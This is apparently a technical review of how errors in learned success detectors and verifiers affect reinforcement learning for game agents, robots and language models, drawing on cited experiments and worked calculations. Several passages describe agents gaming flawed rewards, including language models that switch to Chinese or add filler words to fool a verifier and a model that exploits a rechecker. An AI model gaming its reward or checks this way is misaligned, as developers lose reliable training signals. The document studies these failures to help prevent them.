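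Real agents learn from sampled actions, and they may never escape an inferior one. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines an algorithm's committal rate as how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if the agent samples only that action. It proves that an algorithm can be certain of finding the best policy only if it commits slowly to inferior actions. For example, if the chance of trying something else on attempt t is 1/t², then from the second attempt onwards the agent has a 50% chance of never trying anything else, however long it trains. If the chance is 1/t, the agent is certain to try something else eventually.

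An entropy bonus, a common remedy, rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Mei and colleagues prove that it speeds up convergence, although the final policy differs slightly from the best one. Mei and Osband instead reduce the influence of actions that do worse than average, especially rare ones. Both methods help an agent leave a false positive that gives less reward than the goal. If the false positive gives more reward, they can only help the agent find it sooner.

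### Learned detectors against an exploration bonus

Huang and colleagues compared learned detectors with the exploration bonus DEIR in three games. For Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote 97 instructions covering many rooms. In the Minigrid task, the agent had to touch objects in the right order in a three-by-three grid of rooms, and the environment gave a reward only for completing the whole sequence. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the instructions led towards mining a diamond.

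Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two detectors on images from the games: the single-frame detector Pixl2R, and ELLM-, which compares instructions with changes over time.

DEIR measures novelty within a single episode. Wan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *DEIR*, define its bonus as

bonus = minᵢ [ D(oᵢ, oₜ₊₁)² / (D(τᵢ, τₜ) + ε) ]

where D is the distance between two embeddings, oₜ₊₁ is the new observation, oᵢ is an earlier one, τᵢ and τₜ are the agent's histories up to those points, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The minimum means that the agent earns little for a view that closely resembles even one earlier view. The division is meant to reduce the bonus for novelty that the agent's own actions didn't cause, such as random changes on a screen.

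Huang and colleagues scored each agent by its success rates on the individual instructions:

score = exp( (1/N) Σ ln(1 + sₖ) ) − 1

Here sₖ is the success rate on instruction k and N is the number of instructions. The scores are comparable only within a game:

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| PPO with DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
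| PPO with Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| PPO with ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| PPO with Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| PPO with ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Neither detector improved on plain PPO in any of the games. In Minigrid, DEIR added 30.6 points to PPO's score but only 4.9 when the agent also used Pixl2R. In Crafter, the agents with a detector and DEIR still scored well below plain PPO. In Montezuma's Revenge, these agents scored about the same as the agent with DEIR alone, and the differences were within the variation between runs.

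These results don't isolate the effect of false positives. The detectors in Minigrid also missed many successes, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the game's abstract shapes. In Crafter, the instructions also caused trouble because they followed a fixed order and didn't cover emergencies such as a zombie attack, so even a perfect detector might have lowered the score.

### Why the bonus did not always help

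An exploration bonus can lead an agent to the goal, but false rewards still count toward the agent's return. Suppose the corridor ends at the misjudged cell, the detector gives 0.1 for every step the agent stays there, and the agent gets a bonus b for each cell it enters for the first time in an episode. With γ = 0.9, walking left from the start and staying at the misjudged cell is worth 0.81 + 1.71b, while walking right to the goal is worth 0.349 + 5.86b. The agent prefers the goal only if b is above about 0.11, slightly more than the false reward per step.

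RND's bonus shrinks as observations become familiar, so the agent may return to the false positive later in training. DEIR compares observations only within an episode, so the agent can earn the bonus again in the next episode. But the renewed bonus doesn't help if it is too small to outweigh the false rewards.

Huang and colleagues think that persistent false positives misled their agents and discouraged further exploration. DEIR helped much more when they combined it with BiMI, a reward they designed to produce fewer false positives.

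Exploration may also create false positives by leading the agent into scenes that the detector's training images didn't cover. Pixl2R had about 98% precision and recall on recorded test clips from Crafter, but agents trained with it scored little more than half as much as agents trained with plain PPO. Huang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the difference between the recorded clips and what agents encounter during training.

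### When exploration is too weak

Missed successes delay the first reward more when the agent explores poorly. If an agent reaches the goal in a share p of its episodes and the detector recognises a share q of these successes, the first reward takes 1/(pq) episodes on average. Suppose the agent reaches the goal by chance once in 1,000 episodes. The first reward then takes an average of 1,000 episodes with a perfect detector and 10,000 with one that misses 90% of successes. If an exploration bonus raises the success rate to one in ten, these averages fall to 10 and 100, so the delay caused by missed successes shrinks from 9,000 episodes to 90.

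A detector that misses every success leaves the agent with nothing to learn from. PPO without RND would have had the same problem in room A2 of Montezuma's Revenge.

Robots controlled by large pre-trained models can have the same problem. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) point out that a weak policy succeeds too rarely for its rewards to guide learning, and that repeating the behaviour it already prefers won't improve it. Their method uses a vision-language model to diagnose what happened in a video of an attempt and rewrite the robot's written prompt for the next one. The prompt stays the same throughout an attempt, so the robot tries a whole new behaviour instead of a few random movements.

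### Task difficulty, actions and starting points

Huang and colleagues caution that their results may exaggerate the harm from false positives because their tasks had extremely sparse rewards and required long sequences of actions. They chose these tasks to make the effect of noisy rewards visible, and ruled out Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, partly because its tasks are short.

They also accept that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help exploration, as long as the reward doesn't overstate the agent's progress. In the corridor, whether a false reward helps depends on where it lies. Suppose a wall two steps left of the start forces the agent to turn back. An agent that steps at random then takes 140 steps on average to reach the goal. If the agent has learned to walk first to a one-off false reward eight steps to the right, and then steps at random, it takes 52 on average.

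In their 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues suggest that false positives may do less harm when the agent has fewer actions to choose from. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose an exact sequence of two actions triggers a false positive and an exact sequence of five reaches the goal. With eight actions to choose from, as in their version of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent acting at random is 512 times as likely to complete the shorter sequence as the longer one. With three actions, it is only 27 times as likely. Their experimental evidence is weaker, because the earlier study they cite also used internal game information and ready-made combinations of actions.

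In the same paper, language rewards sped up learning in room A1, the easiest of the three, although only the perfect detector produced a clear speedup. Huang and colleagues add that even a flawed language reward may be worth using when exploration is dangerous or the task consists of repeating the same actions.

Where the agent starts also matters. Montezuma's Revenge always starts in the same place, so a false positive near that place is close to the agent at the start of every episode. The convergence results that Mei and colleagues build on assume that training can start in any state, which rules out a fixed start. If the corridor agent started at random in one of the 11 cells between the two rewards, its chance of reaching the false positive first would fall from 83% to 50%. But varied starts may not be enough, since the Minigrid agents trained on 50 randomly generated layouts and both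 detectors still lowered the average score.

### Exploring without the doubtful reward

Another approach is to let a second agent explore without the detector's reward. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ten Meta-World tasks. Its agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that uses a replay buffer and encourages varied actions. They received a correct reward of 1 for completing the task, and some also received a small reward at every step for how closely the camera image matched the instruction.

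The similarity reward misled the robot on some tasks. When it was supposed to open a door, the arm moved to where it would be after opening the door but never touched the handle. It got stuck there and never succeeded, so it could not learn anything from the correct reward.

Fu and colleagues therefore trained two agents that took turns controlling the arm within an episode. One learned from both rewards, and the other learned only from the correct task reward. Both stored their experience in a shared buffer, so the first agent could learn from successes that the second had helped to reach. The full FuRL method also uses recorded attempts to adjust the similarity scores, so that successful attempts score higher than failed ones. These are the success rates for the fixed-goal versions of the tasks, averaged over five runs:

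| Task | Task reward only | Similarity reward added | Similarity reward, two agents | Full FuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a door | 50% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a window | 80% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Press a button | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 37% | 28% | 54% | 76% |

Adding the similarity reward lowered average success from 37% to 28%, so an unreliable reward can hurt even in the short tasks that Huang and colleagues excluded. Adding the second agent raised success to 54%, although the first agent still learned from the same two rewards. Much of the harm must therefore have come from failing to find successes. The second agent may have helped more than DEIR did in Minigrid because false rewards never influenced its choices, whereas DEIR's bonus was added to the false rewards, which could outweigh it.

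This approach depends on a correct task reward, which an engineer with a learned detector often lacks. With the similarity reward alone, the agents failed every task. The second agent also has to be able to reach the goal. None of the methods ever succeeded at picking up and placing an object or inserting a peg, which require several steps in sequence. The advantage was smaller when the goal position varied between episodes, with two agents using the similarity reward succeeding 57% of the time, compared with 50% for one agent with only the task reward.

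A later method, *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses a vision-language model to guide exploration. The model identifies the objects mentioned in the task description, and the policy is also trained to reconstruct this information. The agent gets a bonus for accurate reconstruction, which draws it towards the relevant objects. The method worked on five simulated manipulation tasks, even when the researchers added errors to the model's output, and a real robot arm succeeded 80% of the time on one task. Misidentifying an object can still send the agent to the wrong place, but it doesn't directly signal that the task is complete.

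## What changes when the detector also ends the episode or moves the agent on?

The same error rate can do very different amounts of harm depending on what the detector controls. If a false positive only adds reward, the agent can still go on to find the true goal. If it also ends the episode, the agent loses the rest of its attempt. If it moves an instruction pointer, the agent starts the next instruction with the current one unfinished.

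### Ending the episode

A common reward is −1 for every step until success, which encourages the agent to finish quickly. Suppose the agent needs 40 steps to reach the true goal but only five to reach a state that the detector always mistakes for it. Without discounting, the false stop returns −5 and the real success returns −40. The agent prefers the false stop because it ends the penalties sooner, even though it brings no positive reward. If the reward were instead 1 at the end and 0 at every other step, the two returns would be equal.

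Random false positives preserve this ranking but make it hard to learn. If the detector wrongly signals success on 5% of steps, regardless of what the agent does, and episodes last at most 50 steps, an agent that does nothing scores −18.5 on average and one that heads for the goal scores −17.4. The difference is about 1, compared with 10 under a perfect detector. False stops also end most attempts early, so only about 14% last long enough to reach the goal.

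The incentive is different when the detector gives the reward but something else ends the episode, such as a human operator. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps unless the agent truly succeeds sooner. The detector gives a reward of 1 for success and, at random, on 5% of other steps. An agent that idles for 50 steps earns 50 × 0.05, or 2.5, on average. An agent that succeeds at step 10 averages 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, because success ends the episode and the agent collects no more false rewards. An agent could do better than either by waiting beside the goal and stepping onto it on the last step, which earns an average of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45.

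Random errors preserve the ranking of policies when all episodes have the same length, but here the agent can make its episode longer by not succeeding. A false positive rate above 2.4% makes idling better than succeeding at step 10. Discounting helps only if it is strong. At γ = 0.9, succeeding is worth 0.69 and idling 0.50, but at γ = 0.99, succeeding is worth 1.35 and idling 1.97.

The table compares three rules for ending the episode, with the same 5% of random false positives and no discounting:

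| What ends the episode | Idling | Reaching the goal at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 50-step limit, with a reward of 1 for every step at the goal | 2.5 | 41.45 |
| True success, or the limit | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| Any verdict of success, or the limit | 0.92 | 1 |

Under the last rule, the agent can collect only one reward, so it no longer gains by delaying. But idling earns almost as much as succeeding, so the agent has little to learn from.

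Experiments in imitation learning have produced both kinds of bias. In adversarial imitation learning, a network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and its output becomes the agent's reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared positive, negative and neutral versions of this reward. In every environment, agents with positive rewards failed to learn the task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could also end in other ways, agents with negative rewards finished sooner than agents with neutral ones but succeeded less often.

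These agents had no goal detector, but their incentives match those in the two calculations. Positive rewards before the goal encourage the agent to delay, and negative rewards encourage it to end the episode any way it can.

A single test task can hide such a bias. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore uses two versions of a task in which the agent can alternate between two states or move to a third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards stopping early looks good when the rewards are −1 and does badly when they are +1.

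The agent can end the episode instead of the detector. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) gave agents in BabyAI a "Done" action to do this, which made training significantly faster than running every episode to the time limit.

### A robot arm that stops on the detector's verdict

Liang and colleagues trained a real robot arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table, using a reward close to −1 per step. If ROBOMETER's estimated probability of success at the latest step was above 0.6, the episode ended as a success. Otherwise it ended after 240 steps.

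The base reward was −1 at every step and 0 on success. Liang and colleagues added ROBOMETER's estimate of progress, between 0 and 1, so a step with an estimated progress of 0.3 had a reward of −0.7. The agent could receive a positive reward only at the end of an episode that ROBOMETER classified as successful.

The progress estimate reduces the incentive to stop but doesn't remove it. If the estimate stays at 0.3, a failure that lasts all 240 steps scores −168 before discounting, while a false stop at step 50 scores about −34.

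With ROBOMETER, the arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% in 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. Liang and colleagues also trained the arm with RoboReward-4B, a smaller version of the second reward model in the drawer experiments, and ended the episode whenever this model gave its top score. The success rate then reached only 55%. They attribute the gap to RoboReward giving top scores when the arm handled the wrong object, which ended episodes too early and reinforced the mistake. This is plausible, but each rate comes from only 20 trials. RoboReward both supplied the rewards and ended the episodes, so the comparison can't show how much harm came from wrong rewards and how much from early stops.

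### Moving to the next instruction

Pixl2R and ELLM-, the two learned detectors that Huang and colleagues tested in games, both move the pointer when the rewards for the current instruction add up to the cap of 2.0:

m(t+1) = m(t) + 1 if the total for instruction m(t) has reached the cap, and m(t) otherwise

Here m(t) is the number of the current instruction at step t. The total returns to zero after each move, and the pointer never moves back within an episode.

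This rule depends on how long a score lasts as well as how high it is, so it can accept a near miss that lasts several steps and overlook a brief success. For example, if standing near the rope scores 0.4 for "jump right to the yellow rope", five steps there are enough to move the pointer, but a real jump that scores 0.9 for one step is not.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the instructions include "jump to grab the key" and, two steps later, "use key to open the left door". Suppose the agent waits below the key until its similarity scores reach the cap. The pointer then moves to the next instruction, and the detector stops rewarding the agent for taking the key. The door won't open without the key, so the agent must either go back for it without a reward from the detector or look for more near misses.

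The cap limits what the agent can collect from one false positive, so it can't keep earning reward forever by standing in one place, as it could in the corridor. But each time the agent reaches the cap, it can earn another 2.0 on the next instruction. Over ten instructions, near misses alone could earn about 20, before weighting the detector's reward. An agent that follows every instruction properly earns the same 20, plus 1 from the environment for reaching the goal. The detector therefore gives the agent little reason to prefer real successes, and discounting favours whichever is quicker.

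A false negative keeps the pointer on an instruction the agent has already completed. If the agent climbs down the ladder and the detector misses it, the pointer stays on "climb down the middle ladder". The agent may then correctly move on to walking along the conveyor belt, but the detector still compares this with the ladder instruction and gives little or no reward. A random miss does little harm if the agent stays long enough for the detector to check again. If the detector misses every time, the agent can't earn the rewards for any later instructions.

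For example, suppose there are ten instructions, and the detector has a 10% chance of never recognising that a given one has been completed. An agent that completes all ten would collect nine rewards on average without a pointer. With a pointer, the rewards stop at the first miss, so the average falls to 5.9.

A pointer can thus make both errors worse. After a missed success, the agent has done the necessary work and may still reach the goal if the environment or an exploration bonus rewards it, but after a false positive it may lack something that every later step requires. The damage is much smaller if the later instructions don't depend on the skipped one.

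Liang and colleagues trained their robot arm on a two-stage task where a false positive could cause such a skip. The robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. It had 200 steps for the first stage, and if the detector judged that stage complete, it got another 200 for the second. The base reward was −2 per step in the first stage and −1 in the second, again with the progress estimate added. They chose these values so that the robot would always have an incentive to advance, even if the progress estimates were poor.

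That incentive also applies to false advances, because a robot that completes neither stage can score higher than one that completes both. If estimated progress stays at 0.5, each step subtracts 1.5 from the score in the first stage and 0.5 in the second. A robot that puts the corn in the pot after 100 steps and the lid on after another 100 scores about −199 before discounting. A robot that drops the corn beside the pot at step 50, triggers a false positive and then fails to put the lid on for 200 steps scores −175.

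ROBOMETER's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward's left it at 20%. The untrained robot often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this its top score, which moved the robot on to the lid. After training, the robot dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack. RoboReward had produced some improvement on the bowl task, so its false positives may have done more harm when they also made the robot skip a stage. But the two tasks differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

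### Robots that have finished training

A detector can also control a robot that is no longer learning. In the Google DeepMind study by Hu and colleagues (June 2026), a success detector determined when the planner, the model that issues commands, should give the next one. The researchers compared this detector with a fixed eight-second timer, using 200 trials on each of five tasks per category. The detector was given the simulator's true state to make it as accurate as possible.

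| Task category | Fixed timer | Success detector |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 75.8% | 74.7% |
| Long tasks with several steps | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Tasks with indirect instructions | 72.6% | 80.9% |

The detector didn't help on short tasks, where the robot rarely has to move from one command to another.

When the researchers corrupted the detector's verdicts, an error rate of 10% did no harm, but at 30% and 50%, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The robot wasn't being trained, so false positives could interrupt it but not reinforce bad behavior.

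Repeated checks can explain much of the asymmetry. Suppose the detector checks a command four times while the robot is still working on it, and then keeps checking after the robot has finished. If all errors are independent, the two kinds have these effects:

| Error rate | Chance of finishing without a false stop | Average extra checks after finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 0.1 |
| 30% | 24% | 0.4 |
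| 50% | 6% | 1 |

One false positive in any of the four checks interrupts the command, but a missed success usually causes only a short delay. An interruption isn't always serious, because the planner observes the scene again and can repeat the command. This may be why an error rate of 10% did no harm. The pointer in Pixl2R and ELLM- doesn't allow this kind of retry.

Hu and colleagues warn that a real detector may miss the same success at every check, which would make the wait much longer. Their timer experiments suggest that a long wait would be harmful, because when commands ran too long, the robot ran out of time on tasks with several steps.

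Counting failed checks can limit such a delay. In *MobiAgent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a critic that classifies each sub-task as complete, incomplete or in error. The robot keeps trying while the verdict is "incomplete", but after a set number of checks the planner uses the current camera images to choose a new sub-task. Repeated misses therefore can't keep the robot on a finished sub-task indefinitely, unless the planner makes the same mistake.

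*LADDER* (2026) measured errors that occurred naturally instead of injecting them. Each of its 145 simulated tasks has one to ten subgoals, and each subgoal requires a robot to pick up one object and put it in a given place. Some systems had no detector and moved on after a fixed time, or when the gripper opened after holding something. This amounts to accepting every attempt as a success. In these systems, between 32.6% and 43.4% of subgoals failed because the robot moved on too early and never returned.

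Adding a vision-language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to check each attempt cut these failures to 3.4%. On labelled images, the model accepted only about 3% of unfinished subgoals but missed about 41% of finished ones.

Success on whole tasks rose much less, from 21.7% to 25.0% for the system that relied on the gripper. A version with correct subgoals and verdicts from the simulator's true state gained only about 4.5 points more. Most of the remaining failures came from robots that couldn't move the objects properly or never reached the later subgoals because they kept retrying earlier ones. A correct verdict lets such a robot try again, but the robot can still fail the task if it can't do what the subgoal requires.

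## When do missed successes do more harm?

In most of the experiments so far, the detector stayed the same while the agent learned. Some systems train both at once and use the agent's own attempts as examples of failure. The detector then tends to miss more successes as the agent improves, and these misses can keep the agent from mastering the task.

### A detector that learns to reject success

Adversarial imitation learning trains the detector, called a discriminator, alongside the agent and rewards attempts that look like an expert's demonstrations. In its standard form, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), this can lead to the following loop:

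1. The untrained agent nearly always fails, so it is correct to label its attempts as failures. The discriminator learns to recognise success.
2. Its rewards teach the agent to succeed more often.
3. The agent's successes enter the training data labelled as failures, although they look like the demonstrations.
4. The discriminator lowers its scores for real successes, or it finds irrelevant details, such as the lighting, that set the demonstrations apart.
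5. Success earns the agent little more than failure, so the agent stops improving or gets worse.

A short calculation shows which successes the discriminator rejects first. If it trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and attempts, its best possible score for a behaviour s is

D(s) = e(s) / (e(s) + a(s))

where e(s) is the share of demonstrations that show the behaviour and a(s) is the share of the agent's attempts that do. Suppose the demonstrations show ten ways of completing a task equally often. When the agent uses one of them in 5% of its attempts, that way scores 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. When the agent uses it in 40% of its attempts, the score falls to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector now rejects the method that the agent knows best.

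According to *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), a discriminator that perfectly separates the agent's behavior from the expert's gives the agent a nearly constant reward, so the agent learns nothing from it.

### Testing the loop on instructions

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) measured the harm from missed successes on instruction-following tasks in BabyAI. In GoToLocal, the agent has to go to an object of a given colour and type. In PickupLoc, the instruction may also give the object's location relative to the agent's starting position. In PutNextLocal, the agent has to put one object next to another. Because a final image may not show whether the agent followed such an instruction, the discriminator judged the whole trajectory and gave a reward only at the end.

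The researchers tested whether mislabelled successes were the problem by using the simulator's true labels to remove the agent's successes from the discriminator's examples of failure. The agent never received these labels as reward, so any improvement had to come from the discriminator's cleaner training data.

This filter requires true verdicts, so the researchers also developed a correction that works without them. They took the agent's trajectories and replaced each instruction with a different one chosen at random. A trajectory that ends at the yellow key is a success for "go to the yellow key" but almost certainly a failure for "go to the red ball". The discriminator can therefore use the trajectory and its new instruction as an example of failure, however good the agent has become.

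The swap creates two new problems. The discriminator is no longer trained on the agent's failures paired with their original instructions, so it may reward some of them. It may also learn to reject a pair because the room contains no red ball, regardless of what the agent did. The researchers therefore added a second discriminator, trained to distinguish complete demonstrations from the same demonstrations cut short, and averaged the two rewards.

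For each task, the largest set of demonstrations was just big enough for an agent to reach 99% success by copying the expert's actions, which took between 125,000 and 354,000 demonstrations. The researchers also tried sets an eighth and a sixty-fourth of that size. These are average success rates over three runs for the largest and smallest sets:

| Task | Demonstrations | Copying | GAIL | GAIL with filter | Swapped instructions and second discriminator |
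|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 1/64 | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| GoToLocal | All | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| PickupLoc | 1/64 | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| PickupLoc | All | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| PutNextLocal | 1/64 | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |
| PutNextLocal | All | 99.9% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 99.3% |

With the smallest set of 2,000 demonstrations, the filter nearly doubled the success rate on GoToLocal. With all 125,000, it added only one percentage point, probably because a network can memorise a small set far more easily. On PutNextLocal with the smallest set, the swapped instructions did much better than the filter, even though the filter used true verdicts, possibly because the swaps also teach the discriminator how instructions differ.

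The results are strong evidence that mislabelled successes can ruin training. They don't show that missed successes are worse than false positives, because the researchers didn't inject false positives for comparison.

One variant shows how the correction can produce false positives. It swapped the instructions in the expert's demonstrations instead of those in the agent's trajectories, so the discriminator never trained on the agent's behaviour. With all the PutNextLocal demonstrations, success fell to 53.1%, far below ordinary GAIL. The researchers think the agent exploited the discriminator's errors. Adding the second discriminator raised success to 99.6%.

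### Discarding the most successful-looking attempts

An earlier remedy removes the agent's likely successes from the failure examples without checking whether they are real. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a detector on instructions paired with images of completed tasks, and used states the agent had visited as examples of failure. Before each update, they ranked these states by the detector's score and discarded the highest-scoring ones.

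They tested the method in a five-by-five grid, with instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The method worked best when they kept only the lowest-scoring 25% of states, with the agent succeeding 99.5% of the time. When they kept more, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

Discarding 75% makes sense for an agent that completes the task after eight of an episode's 30 steps and then stays put, because it spends 73% of the episode in a goal state. The best share to discard therefore depends on how good the agent is. If only 5% of its states are successes, at least 70 of every 75 discarded states are failures. The detector never learns to reject these failures, which are the ones that look most like success, so discarding too many states risks more false positives. If 90% of the states are successes,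 at least 15 of the 25 that remain are successes mislabelled as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues also saw false positives increase when they discarded too few states, so the mislabelled successes may have made the detector less accurate in general, not just more likely to miss successes.

Bahdanau and colleagues also tracked both errors during training. Missed successes stayed below 3%, while false positives started at 20% to 50%, depending on how many states they kept. Even so, the agent learned faster than one trained by the same algorithm on the true reward. They suggest that the early false positives acted as a curriculum, because rewards were easy to earn at first and became rarer as the detector improved.

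This exception to the rule that false positives do more harm depends on the detector continuing to learn. When the agent exploited a false positive, the states it visited could become new examples of failure, and training on them could correct the error. A detector that stays fixed while the agent trains can't be corrected this way.

### Treating attempts as a mixture

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the agent's attempts should be treated as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, rather than as failures. Positive-unlabelled learning can train a detector on such a mixture without first separating the successes from the failures.

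Let R be the average penalty that the detector pays when its training examples carry the label "failure", and let η be the share of attempts that succeed. The penalty on the real failures is then

(1 − η) · R(failures) = R(attempts) − η · R(successes)

The demonstrations are used in place of the agent's successes, so both terms on the right can be calculated without labelling any attempt. Suppose half the attempts succeed, and a good detector receives a penalty of 2 for each success labelled as a failure and 0.1 for each real failure. The average penalty over all attempts is 1.05. Subtracting 0.5 × 2 leaves 0.05, which is the failures' contribution, so the detector is no longer penalised for recognising the agent's successes.

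The engineer has to choose η, and a wrong choice brings back one of the errors. With η set to 0.2 in this example, 0.65 of the penalty remains, most of it for recognising successes, so training pushes the detector towards missing them. If η is 0.8, the remaining penalty is −0.55, and training favours giving high scores too freely. Xu and Denil limit how far the remaining penalty can fall below zero.

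They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. In the lifting task, they measured missed successes directly by testing the discriminator on expert demonstrations it hadn't trained on. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer of these but still accepted all the demonstrations it had trained on. The new discriminator accepted both sets throughout. The agent trained with it reached nearly expert performance at lifting and clearly outperformed GAIL at stacking, though it didn't master stacking.

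In the lifting task, the discriminator rejected everything when η was low and accepted everything when it was high. A value of 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil kept η constant during each run, although the true share of successes rises as the agent improves. A constant η may therefore be too high early in training, making false positives more likely, and too low later, making misses more likely.

### When a valid method never earns a reward

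A detector that doesn't learn during training can still miss every success of one kind. The harm depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose an agent completes a task 90% of the time with one method and 60% of the time with another, and the detector recognises only the second. The agent maximises its detected success rate by switching to the second method. Its true success rate then falls from 90% to 60% with no false positives, while the detected rate rises from zero to 60%.

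A fixed false negative may only delay learning if the agent can find an equally good way to succeed that the detector accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every correct arithmetic answer written in English, so at first it missed nearly all correct answers. One language model learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repetitive English words that made the language-identification software misidentify the language. Both then learned the arithmetic, although later than with an accurate verifier.

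This is good evidence that a very high false negative rate doesn't always ruin training. But the models avoided this because they could change the form of their answers without changing the arithmetic. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, no change of form earns a reward, and the model learns nothing there.

### When a miss lasts for the whole episode

Repeated checks correct random misses but not persistent ones, such as when a robot's arm hides the object from the camera. Suppose an agent receives −1 per step until the detector signals success, for at most 50 steps, and reaches the goal after ten. If the detector misses 30% of successes independently at each step, an agent that waits at the goal needs 0.4 extra steps on average, for an average return of −10.4. If the detector instead never signals success in 30% of episodes, the average return is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−50),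 or −22.

A false positive that always ends the episode after 15 steps gives a return of −15. The agent would ignore it if misses were independent but prefer it if they were persistent.

Persistent misses may also be one reason the real robot arm's training diverged under the exact-match reward. They can also delay a robot that works through a list of commands.

### When successes are rare

Missing a few successes matters most when the agent has only a few to learn from. Many language models are trained by sampling several answers to each question and reinforcing those with above-average rewards for the group. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

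Suppose a model gives eight answers to each question. The table shows how often a group contains both rewarded and unrewarded answers, if the detector never rewards a wrong one:

| True success rate | No misses | Half of successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% |

Missing half the successes removes nearly half of the useful groups when the success rate is 5%, but less than a tenth when it is 50%.

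*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in mathematics training with eight answers per question. Early in training, a rule-based checker found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, but language models that rechecked the answers found none for only 35%. The model lost the training signal on the questions where it had most to learn. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar concentration of errors in a study outside reinforcement learning, where a language-model verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

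When successes are rare, false rewards can easily outnumber real ones, so misses do more harm than false positives only if the detector makes very few false positives.

### Detectors that rarely accept a failure

Rule-based checkers for mathematics often meet this condition. They compare a model's final answer with a reference answer and may reject a correct answer because of its notation or units. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which such a checker missed 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Of 226,000 answers that Xu and colleagues' checker rejected, 38.5% were correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also describes misses as particularly common in this kind of training.

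Rule-based checkers can miss a larger share of correct answers as the agent improves, even though their rules never change. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that they recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder questions whose answers the rules handled badly.

Reducing these misses improved accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck every answer that the rules rejected. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Almost all of the first model's gain came from one test, made up of questions the researchers had chosen because the answers were hard to verify. Its accuracy on that test rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while its accuracy on the other three changed by about one point each.

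*From Accuracy to Robustness* provides broader evidence. During training, using a language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. Longer training with the rules alone didn't close the gap. On general science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

Rechecking can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it risks adding false positives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that misses held training back, and it tried to remove more of them with a second rechecker trained specifically for the job. On recorded answers that the rules had rejected, the new rechecker recognised 62% of the correct ones, compared with 49% for the original, and its precision was also higher. But when it was used during training, average accuracy peaked at only 55.6%, and the language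 model learned to exploit it by producing patterns that the rechecker wrongly accepted.

When both errors are random and common, neither is consistently worse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a language model to write programs under 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, from 5% to 50%. These are its best average test scores for four of them:

| False negative rate | False positive rate | Best score |
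|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.896 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.878 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.860 |
| 15% | 50% | 0.886 |

Swapping the two rates gives ten such pairs. The model did better with more misses in six, better with more false positives in three, and equally well in one. The largest difference, 0.026, favoured more false positives. Nearly every score comes from a single run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

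## How should a detector be built and tuned, given the asymmetry?

Raising the detector's threshold reduces false positives but makes the detector miss more successes. For both errors to fall, the detector must get better at telling success from failure, so it helps to know which failures it mistakes for success.

### What similarity scores overlook

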